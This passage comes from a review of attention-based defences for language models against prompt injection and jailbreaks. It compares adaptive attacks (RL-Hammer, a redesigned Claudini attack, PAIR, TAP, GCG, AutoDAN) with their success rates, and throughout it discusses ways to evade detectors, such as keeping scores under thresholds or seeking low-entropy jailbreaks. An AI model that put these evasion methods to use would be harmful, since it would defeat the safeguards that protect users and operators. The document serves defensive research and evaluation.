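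The researchers also trained an attacker on GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed model from OpenAI. It succeeded against that model 36% of the time at medium effort. A small open-weight model with Heads of Security resisted RL-Hammer better than this much newer model did. An attack counts as successful only if the target's first tool call uses the attacker's chosen tool, so the test could miss attacks that take effect later in a task.

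### An attack redesigned to break Heads of Security

White-box attackers did much better. Claudini uses a language model to improve attack algorithms, and several of its creators also worked on Heads of Security. The language model changes an algorithm, tests the new version and bases the next change on the results. Shilov and colleagues had Claudini develop 50 versions against GPT-OSS-20B defended by Heads of Security, using six practice cases. The version they selected succeeded on three of the six.

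They then tested this version on 100 new cases from AgentDojo and 100 from InjecAgent. Each attack could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The table shows roughly how many operations the attacks needed to succeed on half the cases.

| Benchmark | No defence or Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

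Heads of Security makes the attack require about three times as much computation. For a model this small, that may not deter many attackers. On hardware that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the AgentDojo attack would need about ten minutes per case instead of four.

With the full budget, the attack succeeded in 90% of the InjecAgent cases against Heads of Security, compared with 95% without a defence and 100% against Meta-SecAlign. These rates count a case as a success if any suffix found during the attack worked. If the attacker can use only the suffix that the algorithm selects at the end, the rate against Heads of Security is 84%.

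Redesigning the attack made it far more successful. With the same budget and on the same InjecAgent cases, the best existing Claudini attack succeeded only 2% of the time against Heads of Security. Testing with that attack alone would have made the defence look almost unbreakable on this benchmark. The existing attack succeeded on 31% of cases without a defence, so the redesign improved the attack in general as well as tailoring it to Heads of Security.

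The AgentDojo cases show that a static test can reveal little. The researchers chose only cases in which a fixed attack had failed against all three versions of the model. The redesigned attack succeeded in more than 80% of these cases when the model had no defence, and in more than half when it was defended by Heads of Security.

Attacking Llama-3.3-70B this way takes far more computing power. The researchers raised the computing budget fifty-fold and could run only 20 AgentDojo cases. The attack succeeded on 12 without a defence, 7 with Heads of Security and 6 with Meta-SecAlign. These numbers are too small to rank the two defences, and even the fall from 12 to 7 could be due to chance. Shilov and colleagues conclude that their defence is harder to attack than the alternatives, but they don't rule out that a capable and determined attacker could succeed.

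### Rennervate

Zhong and colleagues used black-box and white-box methods to attack Rennervate, a defence that finds injected words and deletes them. For the black-box tests, they adapted PAIR and TAP to write injections instead of jailbreaks. PAIR could make up to 20 queries per attack and TAP up to 70, and each produced 100 injections per model. The table shows the attack success rate without and then with the defence.

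| Model | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 6B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Dolly 7B | 100% → 1% | 100% → 2% |
| Falcon 7B | 94% → 1% | 100% → 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% → 19% | 95% → 9% |

Rennervate does very well on four of the models, but on Llama 3, PAIR's attacks succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 0.2% for fixed injections. The attackers' query limits were also fairly low. PAIR had to give up after 20 queries, while the median successful search by Nasr and colleagues against PIGuard needed 46.

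The white-box test used 500 steps of GCG on Llama 2, with the added aim of making Rennervate's detector classify the data as clean. Across five datasets, the attack succeeded between 93% and 99.5% of the time without the defence, and between 0% and 5% with it.

But the second aim barely helped the attacker. The average success rate against Rennervate was 2.4%, compared with 2.2% for ordinary GCG in the static test. Perhaps an injection can't easily control the model without leaving a trace in its attention. Or the attack may have optimised poorly for both aims at once, especially since the detector uses attention from a draft answer that changes as the attack changes. Zhong and colleagues don't report how far the attack lowered the detector's scores, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

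Llama 2 was also one of the two models on which neither black-box attack ever succeeded. A white-box attack on Llama 3, where Rennervate was weakest, would be more informative.

### BASIS

BASIS rejects a prompt only if its existence probe and its breach probe both flag it, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them. Qin and colleagues tried GCG and AutoDAN against each probe, giving the attacker access to the probe scores. They used 50 injections for each combination of attack and probe, all on Qwen3-8B with a single sentiment classification template.

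| Attack | Works without BASIS | Works despite BASIS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injections | 10% | 0.6% |
| GCG against the breach probe | 90% | 24% |
| AutoDAN against the breach probe | 100% | 0% |
| GCG against the existence probe | 100% | 0% |
| AutoDAN against the existence probe | 98% | 0% |

GCG raised the success rate against BASIS from 0.6% to 24% in two ways. It made injections work on the model nine times as often, and it made BASIS miss 27% of the working injections instead of 6%. BASIS still blocked most working injections, but an attacker who can try several would probably get one through.

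The existence probe was harder to fool, even though it uses only about ten heads in this model, compared with 100 to 300 for the breach probe. One likely reason is that clean and injected prompts get very different existence scores, so an attack has to change the score a lot to make an injection look clean. The breach scores of successful and failed injections overlap, so a small change can be enough to make a successful injection look like a failed one. The attacks on the existence probe may also have been weak. The paper doesn't report how much they lowered its score.

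These rates are imprecise because each attack was tested with only 50 injections. A measured rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 37%, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 6% or 7%. The test also covers one of the easier tasks for BASIS, which let through many more ordinary injections in the static translation tests on Qwen3-32B.

### AttentionSwitch and ASGuard

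Obidov and colleagues tested AttentionSwitch, a defence that rescales selected attention heads, against GCG optimised directly on the defended models and PAIR, which refined its prompts based on the models' replies. They trained the defence on only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, and tested each combination of model and attack on 235 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates for AttentionSwitch and two other defences, averaged over five models.

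| Defence | Adaptive GCG | Adaptive PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 51% |
| AttentionSwitch | 11% | 18% |
| DDPO | 15% | 26% |
| ASGuard | 24% | 45% |

AttentionSwitch stops almost two thirds of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise succeed. The two adaptive attacks succeed against it about 15% of the time on average, compared with 3.4% for attacks in the main static test with 30 training examples. The gap isn't purely due to adaptation, because the static test covered a different mix of attacks and its training examples included jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

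AttentionSwitch's protection varied widely between models. On Vicuna 13B, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 53% to 8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced PAIR's success rate only from 29% to 22%, a drop that could partly be chance. On DeepSeek 7B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 42% to 29%.

PAIR did better than GCG on average, both with and without the defence, although it has no access to the model's weights. The scoring could explain part of this gap. The researchers count an attack as successful whenever WildGuard doesn't classify the reply as a refusal, but PAIR can rewrite a request until it is no longer very harmful, and a model that answers it may have done nothing wrong. Judging whether each reply provides what the attacker originally wanted would give a clearer comparison.

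ASGuard reduced PAIR's success rate from 70% to 49% on OpenChat and from 42% to 30% on Gemma 3, but it hardly changed the rate on DeepSeek and made no improvement on Llama or Vicuna. Adaptive tests of attention defences by people who didn't design them are rare, but this one wasn't very fair to ASGuard, which is meant to repair a single known weakness and had only 15 plain harmful requests to learn from. The test doesn't show how well the intended repair works against an attacker who tries to get around it.

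### Attention Tracker and the missing tests

Attention Tracker has also been tested independently by Jia and colleagues, who found it largely ineffective. This is consistent with its poor results on AgentDojo, where it had difficulty recognising even ordinary injections. Zhong and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both used Attention Tracker as a static baseline but didn't include it in their adaptive tests.

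No adaptive test of ABD, AttentionDefense or DeTAM appears to have been published. The existing results leave different questions open for each.

Pu and colleagues' own attack, ABA, raises the attention entropy that ABD uses as a warning sign. An attacker who knew about ABD would instead look for jailbreaks with low entropy. Such jailbreaks might be less effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

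The system that generated the novel jailbreaks for testing AttentionDefense didn't try to evade the detector. An attacker could easily study Phi-2, the small model that supplies the attention weights, because it is publicly available. The detector's classifier could remain private, though the attacker might train a similar one. The detector and the protected model are also separate, so a prompt could get past the detector and still control the protected model.

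It is an open question whether an attacker can deliberately mislead DeTAM's search for the user's real request, so that it boosts the wrong words. Obidov and colleagues discuss DeTAM, but besides their own method they tested only ASGuard and DDPO.

### The adaptive tests side by side

The next table lists the tests that report success rates. In every white-box test, the attacker could optimise against the defended model or the detector's scores. Each defence's developers ran its tests, except for ASGuard, which AttentionSwitch's developers tested.

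| Defence and model | Attack and access | Budget or size of test | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Sharpening, four models | GCG, white-box | 2,000 steps | 42% | 23–34% |
| Heads of Security, GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | RL-Hammer, black-box | 1,240 training steps | 97% | 10% |
| Heads of Security, GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | RL-Hammer, black-box | 1,240 training steps | 100% | 36% |
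| Heads of Security, Llama-3.3-70B | RL-Hammer, black-box | 1,240 training steps | 99% | 1% |
| Heads of Security, GPT-OSS-20B | Redesigned Claudini attack, white-box | 10¹⁷ operations per case | 95% | 90% |
| Heads of Security, Llama-3.3-70B | Redesigned Claudini attack, white-box | 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per case | 60% | 35% |
| Rennervate, five models | PAIR, black-box | 20 queries | 94–100% | 0–19% |
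| Rennervate, five models | TAP, black-box | 70 queries | 95–100% | 0–9% |
| Rennervate, Llama 2 7B | GCG with evasion, white-box | 500 steps | 93–99.5% | 0–5% |
| BASIS, Qwen3-8B | GCG and AutoDAN with evasion, white-box | 50 injections per attack | 90–100% | 0–24% |
| AttentionSwitch, five models | GCG, white-box | 235 requests per model | 30% | 11% |
| AttentionSwitch, five models | PAIR, black-box | 235 requests per model | 51% | 18% |
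| ASGuard, five models | GCG, white-box | 235 requests per model | 30% | 24% |
| ASGuard, five models | PAIR, black-box | 235 requests per model | 51% | 45% |

The last column can't be used to rank the defences, because Attention Sharpening, AttentionSwitch and ASGuard faced jailbreaks while the others faced prompt injections. The same defence can also look excellent or poor depending on the attack, as Heads of Security does on GPT-OSS-20B.

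### Deciding whether to act

ABD, AttentionDefense, Attention Tracker, BASIS and Rennervate act only when a score suggests an attack. If an attacker keeps the score on the safe side of the threshold, the model processes the prompt without protection. Attention Sharpening, Heads of Security and AttentionSwitch run on every prompt, so the attacker has to beat the altered model.

Judging by the table, Rennervate and BASIS did better against white-box attackers than Heads of Security did. But the comparison probably favours these two detectors, because they faced standard attacks with an added aim, whereas Heads of Security faced an attack that had been redesigned over 50 rounds. The low attack success rates against the detectors could be like the 2% rate against Heads of Security before the redesign. A similar search for better attacks on the two detectors would show whether their advantage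 is real.

Always-on defences are easier to test properly because the attacker has a single aim and can often use an existing attack without changing its objective. An attack on a detector must both make the model obey and avoid detection, and if it balances these aims poorly, the detector can look stronger than it is.

The two designs also put different limits on how strong a defence can be. A detector leaves most harmless prompts alone, so its response can be drastic, such as blocking the prompt or deleting text. An always-on defence affects ordinary use more as it becomes stricter, as happened with Attention Sharpening and Heads of Security.

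How well a defence holds up may depend more on how much the attacker can influence it than on whether it is always on. In Heads of Security, the strength of each gate depends only on labels that the software assigns, so an attacker can't reopen a gate by rewording an injection and can only try to raise the injection's attention scores enough to overcome the gate. AttentionSwitch calculates its scaling factors from the prompt, so a carefully chosen prompt might keep them close to 1 and leave the model almost unchanged. DeTAM is also always on, but it decides which words to boost based on text that the attacker writes.

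An operator could combine the two designs, so that an attacker would have to both evade a detector and beat an altered model. However, Heads of Security changes the attention weights that Attention Tracker and BASIS measure, so the operator would have to recalibrate the detectors' heads, probes and thresholds. An adaptive test would then have to target the combination, since an attack that fails against each defence separately might still exploit a weakness in how they work together.
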